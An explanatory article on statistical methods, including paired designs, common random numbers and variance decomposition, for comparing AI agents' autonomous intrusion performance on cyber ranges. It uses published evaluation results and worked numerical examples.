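# Paired designs and common random numbers for comparing AI models on intrusion ranges

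## Intrusion ranges and why repeated runs differ

An intrusion range is an isolated network of real or simulated machines on which an agent attempts a multi-step intrusion. Security professionals usually call it a cyber range and have long used such ranges to train people. Evaluators now also use them to measure how far an AI system gets without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test new models, use ranges that experts build by hand. In their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, they describe these ranges as networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that form a chain of attack steps, beginning where the intruder already has a way in (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

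Much of the published evidence comes from a single range, "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network with 4 subnets and about 20 hosts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI, which built the range, estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

A run is one attempt by one agent on one range, from a defined starting state to a stopping rule. The agent consists of a model, the trained network that reads and produces text, and a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scaffold for "The Last Ones" as a ReAct-style agent, in which the model repeatedly reasons, issues a command and reads the output. The agent has the tools of Kali Linux (an operating system for security testers), and it compacts old text so that a long run still fits in the model's memory.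 The stopping rule is a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Changing either the model or the scaffold produces a different agent, so the same methods can compare two models or two versions of one scaffold.

Evaluators score a run by whether it completes the whole range, or they give credit for partial progress by counting the steps completed or the hosts compromised. The 32 steps of "The Last Ones" are also grouped into 9 milestones. These finer scores carry more information than a yes or no, but the 32 steps are not 32 separate observations. They form a chain, so a run that gets stuck at step 12 also loses the remaining 20.

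### Seeds, variance and the fixed range

Some ranges have random features. For each run, a program might choose which machine holds a useful password or when a simulated employee logs in. It makes these choices with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A generator given the same seed produces the same sequence.

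Variance measures how widely results scatter, and is the average squared difference from the mean. Covariance measures how two agents' results vary together across the same seeds. It is calculated by multiplying one agent's difference from its own mean by the other's for each seed, then averaging the products. It is positive when both agents tend to do well on the same seeds and badly on the same seeds. In an invented example, agent A completes 10, 14, 20 and 24 steps on four seeds, and agent B completes 8, 13, 17 and 22. A's variance is 29, B's is 26.5 and their covariance is 27.5. The raw scores range from 8 to 24, but A's lead over B is always between 1 and 3 steps. A paired design gives both agents the same seed, task and starting state, and analyses that lead.

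Pairing on seeds helps only when the seed affects the results. Environment variance is the part of the variance that comes from which seed or scenario the agent faced. A single fixed range with no random features has none, because the agent faces the same network in every run, so sharing a seed between two agents gains nothing. The remaining spread is mostly sampling variance, which appears when the same agent repeats the same seed. AISI's posts on "The Last Ones" mention no random features. If the range has none, only more runs or a more informative score would have sharpened the comparisons that follow, and shared seeds would not have helped.

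### What ten runs can tell apart

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions of "The Last Ones". An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later post, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, added results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10.

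Fisher's exact test can be used to judge whether 6 completions in 10 runs is meaningfully better than 3 in 10. If the two models are equally good, the 9 completions are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20 runs, and there are 167,960 ways to place them. In 105,840 of these, the completions split 5 to 4 in one direction or the other, which is as even as possible. The other 62,120 are at least as lopsided as 6 to 3, so the two-sided p-value is 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37. This means two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

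The same arithmetic applies to the two versions of Mythos Preview, which also scored 3 and 6 on "The Last Ones", so that improvement alone could be luck. AISI call the newer checkpoint's cyber results stronger, and they have other evidence, since it also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, "Cooling Tower", that the earlier version could not complete.

If one model finishes 3 of 10 runs, another would have to finish 9 of 10 for the difference to have a p-value below 0.05, as 8 of 10 gives 0.07. If the success rates stayed at 60% and 30%, twenty runs per model would bring p to about 0.11, and thirty would bring it to about 0.04. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, thirty runs for each of two models would cost about $5,100 on one range, not counting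 the machines or the engineers. Evaluators have started to ration runs more carefully. AISI have released an open-source tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough.

Ten runs can reveal large differences between models. In July 2026 UK AISI / CAISI reported that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in 10 attempts, while the two most reliable of the four closed models that had solved it finished 6 and 7 of 10. Fisher's test gives a p of about 0.02 against 7 of 10 and 0.06 against 6 of 10. Kimi K3 also made less progress on average, reaching step 17 while the most capable US models reached 28.5. Ten runs were enough to place Kimi K3 behind the leaders but far too few to rank the leaders among themselves. Ranking such close models is harder and more common, since a developer usually wants to know whether this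 month's model or scaffold beats last month's. Developers do rely on such tests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes external range testing by AISI beside the company's own cyber evaluations.

The shaded bands in AISI's charts span the worst to the best run at each token budget. They show how much single runs vary, but are a poor guide to how precisely ten runs estimate the mean. Such a band also tends to widen as runs are added, so a narrow band over five runs is weak evidence that an agent performs consistently. AISI made 10 runs up to the full 100 million tokens for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus 4.5, it made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 up to 100 million.

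### Eight ranges, three runs each

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an open benchmark that uses eight multi-host ranges instead of a single deep one. The ranges have 156 internal hosts in total. Most are decoys or supporting services, and only three to six per range belong to the intended attack chain. A host counts as compromised once the agent has left a marker file on it, in a protected directory if the task requires administrator rights. The team ran six systems three times each, with matched prompts and limits of 500 steps and two hours. The table shows the share of target hosts each system compromised without hints.

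| System | Single attempt | Mean of three runs | Compromised in at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

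GPT-5.5 leads in every column by enough that its first place is not in doubt. The order below it depends on the column. Qwen-3.7-Max beats Claude Opus 4.7 by seven points on a single attempt, but Opus is ahead by two over three runs, after the team dropped 12 Opus trials that ended in refusals. The percentages are consistent with a total of 41 targets, although the chain hosts the paper lists for each range add up to 43. If the total is 41, Kimi-2.6 took five targets in its single attempt and seven in three runs together. If the single attempt is one of the three, the other two runs added two targets between them.

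An agent's total can stay steady across runs while the targets it reaches change. GPT-5.5 averaged 13 targets per run but reached 18 different ones over three runs, so it cannot have reached the same ones each time. The benchmark's other track, which is not a range, asks agents to find 110 vulnerabilities in 15 separate web applications, and its results are detailed enough to calculate the overlap between runs exactly. GPT-5.5 found 31 of these vulnerabilities at least once and 17 at least twice. Its average of 16.1% means 53 finds over three runs, so it must have found just five vulnerabilities in all three.

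Variation this large also makes it harder to compare conditions. When Liu and colleagues gave the agents a map of the internal network, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 15.0% to 10.6%. With three runs per range, chance is at least as good an explanation as the possibility that the map misled the agent. Concrete hints about the weaknesses had a clearer effect, raising GPT-5.5 from 31.7% to 46.3%.

### Four sources of variation

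Part of the spread comes from differences between ranges in layout, number of decoys and location of weaknesses. The best agents took almost the whole network on some of Liu and colleagues' eight ranges and never got beyond the entry point on others. Those ranges were built by hand and differ greatly. A program that draws a new layout from each seed would probably produce smaller differences of the same kind. Two agents can share this part of the spread if both face the same seeds.

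Events during the run also make results vary. Some hosts in AgentCyberRange restart periodically, which cuts off an agent that has not secured a way back in, and in selected ranges a defender program reacts to suspicious activity. A seed could fix when hosts restart, but not how far each agent has got by then. One may be on its third host while another is still probing its first.

The model's own sampling would make runs differ even if the network did not change. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. One different token can lead to a different command and a different output, after which the two runs have little in common. Liu and colleagues describe two attempts by GPT-5.5 against the same vulnerable service. In one it relied on a ready-made toolkit and failed, and in the other it wrote its own code and took control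 of the host. Giving both agents the same environment seed does not reduce this variation.

Infrastructure faults, such as a provider's interface going down, a login expiring or a container failing to start, affect the score even though they have nothing to do with the agent's skill. The AgentCyberRange software logs whether each run ended in completion, timeout, authentication failure or an exhausted step budget, which helps evaluators separate agent failures from infrastructure failures. Timeouts are harder to attribute. GLM-5.1's runs on the ranges lasted 111 minutes on average under a 120-minute limit, compared with 85 minutes for GPT-5.5, so many of GLM-5.1's runs probably hit the limit. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether the model works slowly or the provider serves it slowly.

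A plain list of final scores mixes all four. To separate the environment's share from the model's, an evaluator needs several seeds or scenarios and repeated runs of the same agent on each.

### The quantity a comparison estimates

Before choosing a design, an evaluator has to say what the comparison is supposed to estimate. Write μ_A(s) for the mean score that agent A would reach over endless repeated runs on scenario s, and μ_B(s) for agent B's. The quantity of interest is

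Δ = the average of μ_A(s) − μ_B(s) over a stated population of scenarios.

Most of the difficulty is in defining the "stated population". With one fixed range, the population has one member, and Δ describes how the two agents compare on that network only. Even ten thousand runs on "The Last Ones" would only show which of two models is better on that range. If a range draws its layout from a seed, the population is every layout the generator can produce, and a modest random sample of seeds can represent it. With eight hand-built ranges, an evaluator may report the average over exactly those eight or treat them as a sample from a wider family of corporate networks. In the second case, the differences between ranges count as error, and eight is a small sample. AISI had only two ranges at the time, so they left the range results out of their estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing.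 In their comparison of open and closed models, they treat the range results as weaker evidence than those from their larger suite of short tasks.

The definition of Δ should also specify how ranges are weighted. Judging by the arithmetic, the AgentCyberRange percentages appear to pool all targets. If so, a range with six chain hosts counts twice as much as the one with three. Averaging range by range would give a different Δ from the same runs and might change the order of the systems in the middle of the table.

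Comparisons also need to state the token budget and the scaffold. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so its lead over another model at 10 million tokens is a different quantity from its lead at 100 million. Comparing GPT-5.5 in Codex with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code estimates the difference between two complete agents, and adding runs or sharing seeds can't show how much of that difference is due to the models.

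## How pairing shrinks the error of a comparison

An evaluator estimates Δ by running both agents and subtracting one average score from the other. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. Sharing seeds changes the standard error by an amount that depends on whether the two agents tend to do well and badly on the same seeds. It does not bias the estimate, because each agent still meets the same mix of scenarios it would meet alone.

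### The variance of a difference

Take one run of agent A and one of agent B. Let a be the amount by which A's score exceeds A's own long-run mean, and b the same for B. The difference between the two scores then misses Δ by a − b, and

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

Averaging over many runs turns the squares into variances and the product into a covariance:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

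In the four-seed example above, the formula gives 29 + 26.5 − 2 × 27.5 = 0.5, which matches the variance of A's leads of 2, 1, 3 and 2 steps. If each agent had run on separate seeds, the covariance would be zero and the variance of the difference would be 55.5. Real agents' results are unlikely to be so closely correlated.

Researchers who simulate queues and factories have long fed the same random draws to the systems they compare, a technique called common random numbers. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, start from this identity. They point out that the systems determine the two variances, so the experimenter can control only the covariance.

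The seed correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), which puts it between −1 and 1. If both agents have the same variance σ², the formula becomes

Var(A − B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

If the scores of agents A and B each have variance σ², the difference between them has variance 2σ² when the agents run on separate seeds. Running both on the same seeds multiplies that variance by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their scores. The multiplier is closer to 1 when the two variances differ. If A's standard deviation is twice B's, for instance, it is 1 − 0.8ρ. Pairing therefore helps less when one agent is so weak that it stalls at the same early step on almost every seed, because its scores barely vary. Averaging over n runs per agent divides the variance by n in either design, so pairing reduces the variance by the same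 proportion at every sample size.

| Seed correlation ρ | Variance, relative to separate seeds | Standard error, relative to separate seeds | Separate-seed runs worth 100 paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 150% | 122% | 67 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 0.36 | 64% | 80% | 156 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 200 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 400 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 32% | 1,000 |

A correlation has to be quite high before the standard error falls much. Halving it takes a ρ of 0.75.

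Correlations of about 0.5 seem to be common when language models answer ordinary benchmark questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models question by question and found that, on many benchmarks, Var(A − B) is about as large as Var(A) alone. For two similar models with no correlation, it would be twice Var(A), so this finding implies a ρ of about 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half of them must beat another by about 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired analysis, but by only 8 points in a paired one. Correlations may well be lower on intrusion ranges, because layouts from a single generator may be much alike, whereas benchmark questions run from trivial to very hard, and because a long run leaves far more room for chance than a short answer.

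### What pairing removes and what it leaves

Not all the variation that comes from seeds disappears when agents share them. One run by agent A on seed s can be split into four parts:

score = μ_A + S(s) + I_A(s) + e.

Here μ_A is A's mean over the whole population of scenarios. The seed effect, S(s), is how much easier or harder seed s is for both agents. The model-by-seed interaction, I_A(s), is how much the seed helps or hurts A in particular. The last part, e, is sampling noise, which differs each time A repeats the seed. Subtracting B's score on the same seed gives

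(μ_A − μ_B) + (I_A(s) − I_B(s)) + (e_A − e_B).

S(s) has cancelled. Both interactions and both noise terms are still there.

Suppose scores are measured in steps completed, and the seed effect has a variance of 9, each model's interaction with the seed a variance of 4, and sampling noise a variance of 12. If these parts are all uncorrelated, including the two models' interactions, each run has a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 steps. With one run per seed, the difference between two models' scores has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50 on separate seeds. On shared seeds the seed effect cancels, so the variance is 4 + 4 + 12 + 12 = 32. The correlation between the two models' scores on shared seeds is 9/25 = 0.36, and 50 × (1 − 0.36) also gives 32.

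The environment accounts for 13 of the 25 units of variance in each run, but pairing cancels only the 9 that affect both agents in the same way. The variance of the difference between the agents therefore falls from 50 to 32, and 24 of the remaining 32 come from the models' own sampling. This reduces the standard error by a fifth, which is useful if seeds are easy to share but too little to fix a comparison that was far too noisy without pairing.

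The cancellation also requires both agents to run the same seeds equally often. If crashes leave A with three runs on an easy seed and one on a hard seed, while B has the reverse, part of the seed effect stays in the difference. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) state in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that, for agent leaderboards in general, shared difficulty cancels only under the same conditions with the same weights, and interactions do not cancel at all. They analysed 22 agent benchmarks with generalizability theory, which splits the variation in test scores by source and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because some models do better in one scaffold than in another.

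Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, because adding tasks does not average out the interaction between model and scaffold. An evaluator who wants to rank models rather than agents therefore needs to add scaffolds rather than seeds.

### New seeds or more repeats

An evaluator who can afford 40 runs per agent might use 40 seeds once each or 10 seeds four times each. With n shared seeds and r runs per agent on each, the variance of the estimated difference is

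2 × (interaction variance + sampling variance / r) / n.

Repeats shrink only the sampling noise, while new seeds shrink everything. The table uses the same invented variances and gives standard errors in steps.

| Allocation of 40 runs per agent | Difference, separate seeds | Difference, shared seeds | One agent's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds, 4 runs each | 1.79 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| 20 seeds, 2 runs each | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
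| 40 seeds, 1 run each | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Forty paired seeds with one run each give the smallest error, 0.89. Ten shared seeds could match that only with an unlimited number of repeats. Using 40 separate seeds per agent gives an error of 1.12, slightly better than 10 shared seeds with four repeats, so a paired comparison with few seeds can have a larger error than an unpaired one with many. Hardy and colleagues find the same pattern with benchmarks. For the same number of tasks, they project a ranking reliability of about 0.75 when the tasks come from nine benchmarks and 0.44 when they come from one.

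New seeds are not always cheap. Someone may have to check that each generated layout can be solved, or build and save a new set of machines. Suppose that preparing a seed costs as much as c runs. With r repeats by both agents, each seed costs c + 2r runs in total, and the best use of a fixed budget is near

r = √(c × sampling variance / (2 × interaction variance)).

With the invented variances, the best number of repeats per seed is √(1.5c), where c is the resources a seed requires, measured in runs. A second repeat becomes worthwhile when c exceeds about 1.33, and three repeats are best when c is 6.

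The formula also shows that repeats are almost as good as new seeds when the interaction is small. The same seeds are probably hard for two versions of one scaffold, which would make their interaction small. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same saved model. The standard error due to the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the standard error due to the models' own randomness. In such a case, averaging several answers per task greatly reduces the error of the comparison. On HumanEval, where the pairs of models were less alike, pairing and averaging together still cut the smallest detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points.

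When a benchmark has a fixed list of questions or a fixed set of hand-built ranges, the only way to collect more data is to repeat runs. If Δ is the average over exactly those ranges, the interaction no longer counts as error. Ten seeds with four runs each would then give a standard error of 0.77, and more repeats could lower it as far as the budget allowed.

Repeating runs on the same seed reduces the variance of a paired difference more than that of an agent's absolute score. On 10 seeds, going from one run per seed to four cuts the variance of the difference by 56%, from 3.2 to 1.4. The variance of one agent's mean falls by only 36%, from 2.5 to 1.6, because it still includes the seed effect. Repeats can help even less on real benchmarks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that differences between problems, rather than between repeated answers, accounted for 59% to 95%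 of the score variance across several models on a code benchmark. At 95%, unlimited repeats would remove only 5% of the variance.

Some repeats are still necessary, because one run per agent and seed cannot separate the interaction between agent and seed from sampling noise. A surprising result on seed 17 might mean that the layout suits model A, or that A was lucky once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which works out how large a benchmark has to be when a language model does the grading, uses three runs per combination for this reason. An evaluator on an intrusion range could run most seeds once and repeat a few to estimate the noise, with little loss of precision.

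Evaluators outside cybersecurity already compare language models on shared seeds. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) tests planning methods on the same seeds, in environments that show the agent only part of their state. The full plan was three runs on each of 300 seeds, but the main results used one run on each of 40. For about the same number of runs, one run on each of 40 seeds was a better choice than three runs on each of 13, though it can't measure how much a method's results vary on the same seed.

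### When a shared seed backfires

Everything so far assumes that the covariance is positive. Glasserman and Yao identify monotonicity as the main condition that guarantees it won't be negative. Suppose that neither system's output ever falls when any of the random draws rises. If both systems receive the same independent draws, a higher draw raises each output or leaves it unchanged, so the covariance of the outputs cannot be negative. In a single-server queue, for example, longer service times delay departures whether the server is fast or slow.

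For simulations in which events unfold over time, Glasserman and Yao add two conditions on the events. The first, noninterruption, is that one event never cancels another that is already scheduled. The second, permutability, is that the same set of events leaves the same events pending regardless of the order in which they happened. If both conditions hold, event timings rise with the draws, and the score rises with the time at which events happen, then sharing the draws gives the smallest variance of any scheme that matches the draws one for one. This result applies both to two versions of the same system and to systems with different structures.

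They also give an example that breaks the rules. Two kinds of job share one queue, and when more of one kind arrive early, the other kind waits longer. A draw that speeds up one output slows down the other, so common random numbers may increase the variance of the comparison. They advise checking what happens when events change order.

Most intrusion ranges fail these conditions. An agent that takes over a machine may shut down a service before its scheduled restart. An agent that finds a password before a simulated employee changes it ends up in a different position from one that finds it afterwards. The draws also often have no natural order. For example, putting a password on machine 7 is not a higher or lower outcome than putting it on machine 3. The theorems therefore do not apply to these ranges, and the sign and size of ρ must be measured.

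Glasserman and Yao also emphasize continuity. If a small change in a system changes its output only slightly for the same draws, the variance of the difference shrinks towards zero as the two systems become alike. Pairing would then help most with two nearly identical scaffolds, which are also the hardest to tell apart. But agents built on language models do not behave this smoothly, because a single token can redirect a run.

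Pairing can make a comparison less precise, even in ordinary simulations. In *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, Wright and Ramsay (1979) simulated a typical warehouse inventory and found that common random numbers produced a negative correlation between the policies they compared, which raised the variance.

The same thing could happen on an intrusion range. In a made-up example, the seed determines with equal probability whether most of the machines run Windows or Linux. A's scaffold has better tools for Windows, and B's has better tools for Linux. A averages 20 steps and B averages 12 on Windows seeds, and the averages are reversed on Linux seeds. Both have a sampling variance of 12. Each agent averages 16 steps overall with a variance of 28, of which 16 comes from the seed. On shared seeds the covariance between their step counts is −16, so the variance of a difference is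 28 + 28 = 56 on separate seeds and 56 + 32 = 88 on shared ones. With 40 runs per agent, sharing seeds raises the standard error of the difference in averages from 1.18 to 1.48.

In terms of the four parts, the two agents' average is 16 on every seed, so there is no seed effect to remove. The interactions are +4 for one agent and −4 for the other, so a shared sample with too many Windows seeds raises A's average and lowers B's. The earlier illustration did not show this effect because it assumed that the two interactions were unrelated. In general, the covariance is the variance of the seed effect plus the covariance of the interactions, so pairing raises the variance of the comparison only when the agents' strengths are so opposed that this sum is negative.

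An evaluator who knows what the seed controls can avoid the problem by using exactly 20 Windows seeds and 20 Linux seeds. The standard error then falls to 0.77, whether or not the agents share the same seeds.

### High correlations in a simulated economy

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) tested paired seeds on TaxAI, a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households learn by trial and error. Sharma compared a government that set taxes and spending with one that could also pay every household a basic income. Sharma trained both under three goals (raising GDP, reducing inequality, or both) and used 22 shared seeds, or 44 runs, for each comparison.

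The correlations were high, ranging across the three goals from 0.92 to 0.99 for GDP and from 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. The table gives the estimated effect of adding the basic income, with 95% confidence intervals. Inequality is on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same wealth.

| Government's goal and measured outcome | ρ | Paired interval | Interval that treats the runs as independent |
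|---|---|---|---|
| GDP: wealth inequality | 0.68 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| GDP and equality: wealth inequality | 0.96 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| GDP and equality: GDP per head (in units of 100,000) | 0.99 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |

At a correlation of 0.68 the paired interval is about 40% narrower than the unpaired one, and at 0.99 it is a tenth as wide. In the middle row, only the paired analysis shows that inequality fell. The two intervals in each row have the same point estimate by construction, so the difference in width is the precision an analyst loses by ignoring the pairing. The comparison does not include a second set of runs on separate seeds.

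These correlations are a poor guide to how strongly two language models' results would correlate on an intrusion range. The two governments differed by a single policy instrument and used the same learning algorithm, whereas agents from different developers have much less in common. Sharma suggests that each seed leads both governments to the same broad tax regime, and that the basic income makes only a local difference within it. For GDP, the typical difference between the two policies on the same seed was mostly below 15% of the variation across seeds.

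Sharma's seed also fixed every source of randomness, including the random choices made during learning, so no sampling noise remained. An environment seed on an intrusion range does not fix the model's own sampling, which limits ρ. If λ is the share of an agent's variance that comes from the environment, ρ cannot exceed √(λ_A × λ_B). In the earlier illustration, λ is 13/25 for both agents, so their correlation could not exceed 0.52, however similar their strengths.

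### A pilot table for deciding whether to pair

Researchers can measure λ before committing to a paired design by running one agent several times on each of several seeds. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, did this for a language model with two billion parameters that handled orders, refunds and shipments in a simulated back office. The simulator made some tool calls return errors or out-of-date information, and made some tools stop working for the rest of the run. A schedule determined which calls would fail, and was keyed to events so that it would mean the same thing in every run. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib ran the model eight times under each of eight schedules, which gives an 8×8 table of successes and failures per task and 1,024 runs in all.

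The calculation compares the rows of such a table, one row per seed. Suppose, again with invented numbers chosen to match the earlier illustration, that on an intrusion range the scores within a row have an average variance of 12 steps squared, and the eight row means have a variance of 14.5. Each row mean averages only eight runs, so sampling noise accounts for 12/8 = 1.5 of the variance between row means. Subtracting it leaves an environment variance of 13, and λ is 13/(13 + 12) = 0.52.

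Sakib found that the fault schedule explained 33 to 38% of the variance in the model's results before training and 44 to 53% after, perhaps because a more competent model makes fewer mistakes of its own and fails mostly when the tools do. This share, λ, is also the correlation between two runs of the same model on the same schedule, so sharing a schedule would cut the variance of their difference by about a third before training and about half after it. Because λ changed with training, a value measured on last year's model may not hold for this year's.

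A simulator's designer can change these percentages a good deal. Sakib's first version gave a λ of 0.03, which is about what an 8×8 table shows on average when the schedule has no effect, because the method sets negative estimates to zero. Sakib then changed how faults attached to events, added longer outages and a limit on tool calls, and fixed faulty tools and tasks on which the scores had no room to vary. The final mixture of faults was calibrated to affect the scores. The results show that environment randomness can account for a third of an agent's variance, but they give no reason to expect that share on an untuned range.

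Sharing schedules makes estimates of an agent's absolute score less precise. If λ is 0.35, eight runs on one schedule give as much information about the agent's average success rate as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.35), or about 2.3, runs on separate schedules. Sakib was mainly interested in training, where the model learns from differences between runs of the same task, and shared schedules produced many ties there. Under tool faults, all eight runs received the same score in slightly more than half of the groups, compared with about 13% when each run had its own schedule. Completing a whole range is also scored yes or no, so runs could tie just as often.

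A pilot on an intrusion range needs to run both agents, because the λ from one agent's table includes that agent's interaction with the seed and so sets only an upper limit on what pairing can gain. The covariance between the two agents' mean scores on the same seeds measures the variation they share. In the running illustration it would be about 9, compared with an environment variance of 13 for each agent. If λ is close to zero, the evaluator can skip the engineering needed to make seeds shareable. If λ is large but the covariance is close to zero or negative, the agents find different seeds hard, and the money is better spent on more seeds or on balancing the types of scenario.

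An 8×8 table takes 64 runs, which would cost $5,440 for one agent on one range at the $85 per run that AISI reported for its longest attempts. Running two agents twice on each of eight seeds would cost half as much but give only a rough estimate of ρ. With eight seeds, an observed correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.85. A pilot this small can reveal a seed that dominates the results, but it can't show whether pairing helps modestly or not at all.

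Ho attempted a similar split for cyber agents in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project for a Stanford course. Ho ran four models once on each of two practice targets, a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Differences between models accounted for 75.0% of the variance in scores, the model-by-scenario interaction for 22.2% and the scenario for 2.8%. The scores measured how safely the agents worked rather than how far they got, for example whether the target stayed available and whether the agents exposed personal records.

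Taken at face value, the figures suggest a ρ of only 2.8/(2.8 + 22.2), or 0.11, but two scenarios are far too few to estimate a scenario variance, and with one run per combination the 22.2% includes sampling noise. Ho's separate counts of vulnerabilities found also suggest a low ρ. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 and Claude Haiku found 7, but at the water plant Haiku found 8 of 10 and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini only 2. That could be a strong interaction or one unlucky run, and repeating each of the eight combinations even once would have helped show which.

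## Giving both runs the same environment randomness

Pairing reduces error only if both agents face the same environment, and starting both runs from the same seed does not guarantee that. The seed of an ordinary random number generator fixes a sequence of numbers, and each request for a number, or draw, takes the next one. Once one agent triggers an extra draw, every later event in its run gets a different number than the same event gets in the other agent's run.

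### How two runs drift apart

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows the problem with a small disease model in which people can't infect each other. The program works through a list of people in order. For each person it draws a number between 0 and 1, and the person becomes infected if the number is below their risk. If they are infected, the program makes another draw for their incubation time, the delay before symptoms. An analyst runs the program twice from the same seed, once with nobody vaccinated and once with person 1 vaccinated.

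Suppose each person's risk is 0.4, the vaccine halves it, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.30, 0.65 and 0.15.

| Number | Without the vaccine | With person 1 vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Person 1's infection: below 0.4, infected | Person 1's infection: above 0.2, not infected |
| 0.65 | Person 1's incubation time | Person 2's infection: above 0.4, not infected |
| 0.15 | Person 2's infection: below 0.4, infected | Unused |

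The vaccine seems to prevent two infections, even though person 2 never received it and could not have caught anything from person 1. If the second and third numbers were swapped, person 2 would become infected only in the vaccinated run, and the vaccine would seem useless. The code has linked two people who are unrelated in the model. Buffalo and colleagues write the position of the number that decides person 2's infection as K₂ = 2 + I₁, where I₁ is 1 if person 1 becomes infected and 0 otherwise.

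The same thing happens on an intrusion range where the random events are background logins and service faults. In a made-up example, a program draws a random number every ten minutes and logs in a simulated administrator if the number is below 0.5. It then draws another, and the file server fails if that number is below 0.1. The program also draws a number whenever the agent tries something that works only some of the time. The next four numbers are 0.72, 0.04, 0.31 and 0.88. Agent A spends the first ten minutes reading files, while agent B makes one attempt that needs a draw.

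| Number | Agent A's run | Agent B's run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 10:10 login: nobody logs in | Outcome of B's attempt |
| 0.04 | 10:10 fault: the file server fails | 10:10 login: the administrator logs in |
| 0.31 | 10:20 login: the administrator logs in | 10:10 fault: none |
| 0.88 | 10:20 fault: none | 10:20 login: nobody logs in |

Agent A has to work around a broken file server at 10:10 and agent B does not, even though both runs used the same seed. Logins and faults still happen with the right probabilities in each run, so the comparison stays unbiased. But the covariance between the two agents' results falls, and Buffalo and colleagues warn that it can even turn negative.

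Two runs with the same events but slightly different probabilities can also use up different amounts of the random number sequence, because some methods of drawing from a complicated distribution discard numbers until one fits.

An agent on an intrusion range may issue hundreds of commands, so if their outcomes and the background events draw from the same random number generator, two runs will probably lose alignment within minutes. The agent's actions can't affect draws that the program makes before the agent starts, so sharing an ordinary seed is enough if the seed controls only the network layout and password placement and the program sets both at the start. The remedies below matter for ranges where random events continue during the run.

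### Keeping the draws aligned

One remedy is to write the program so that both runs always make the same number of draws. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* uses this method to compare 12 interventions with a baseline. Its program restarts the generator from the same value before each intervention and keeps the generator state the same at all corresponding points in two runs. In the two-person example, the program could draw an incubation time for everybody and ignore it for people who stay healthy. Matching the number of draws is hard on a range, because the agent may act ten times or a thousand between two background events, and no fixed number of dummy draws would work for both.

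A stronger remedy is to give each class of event its own stream, produced by a separate generator with its own starting point. If logins, faults and the outcomes of the agent's attempts each have a stream, B's extra attempt no longer affects the administrator's logins or the file server. Alignment can still fail within a stream. If B disables one employee's account, the program stops drawing for that employee, which shifts everybody else's later logins. Buffalo and colleagues call the method coarse for this reason, and point out that choosing how finely to divide the streams requires anticipating every path the program might take.

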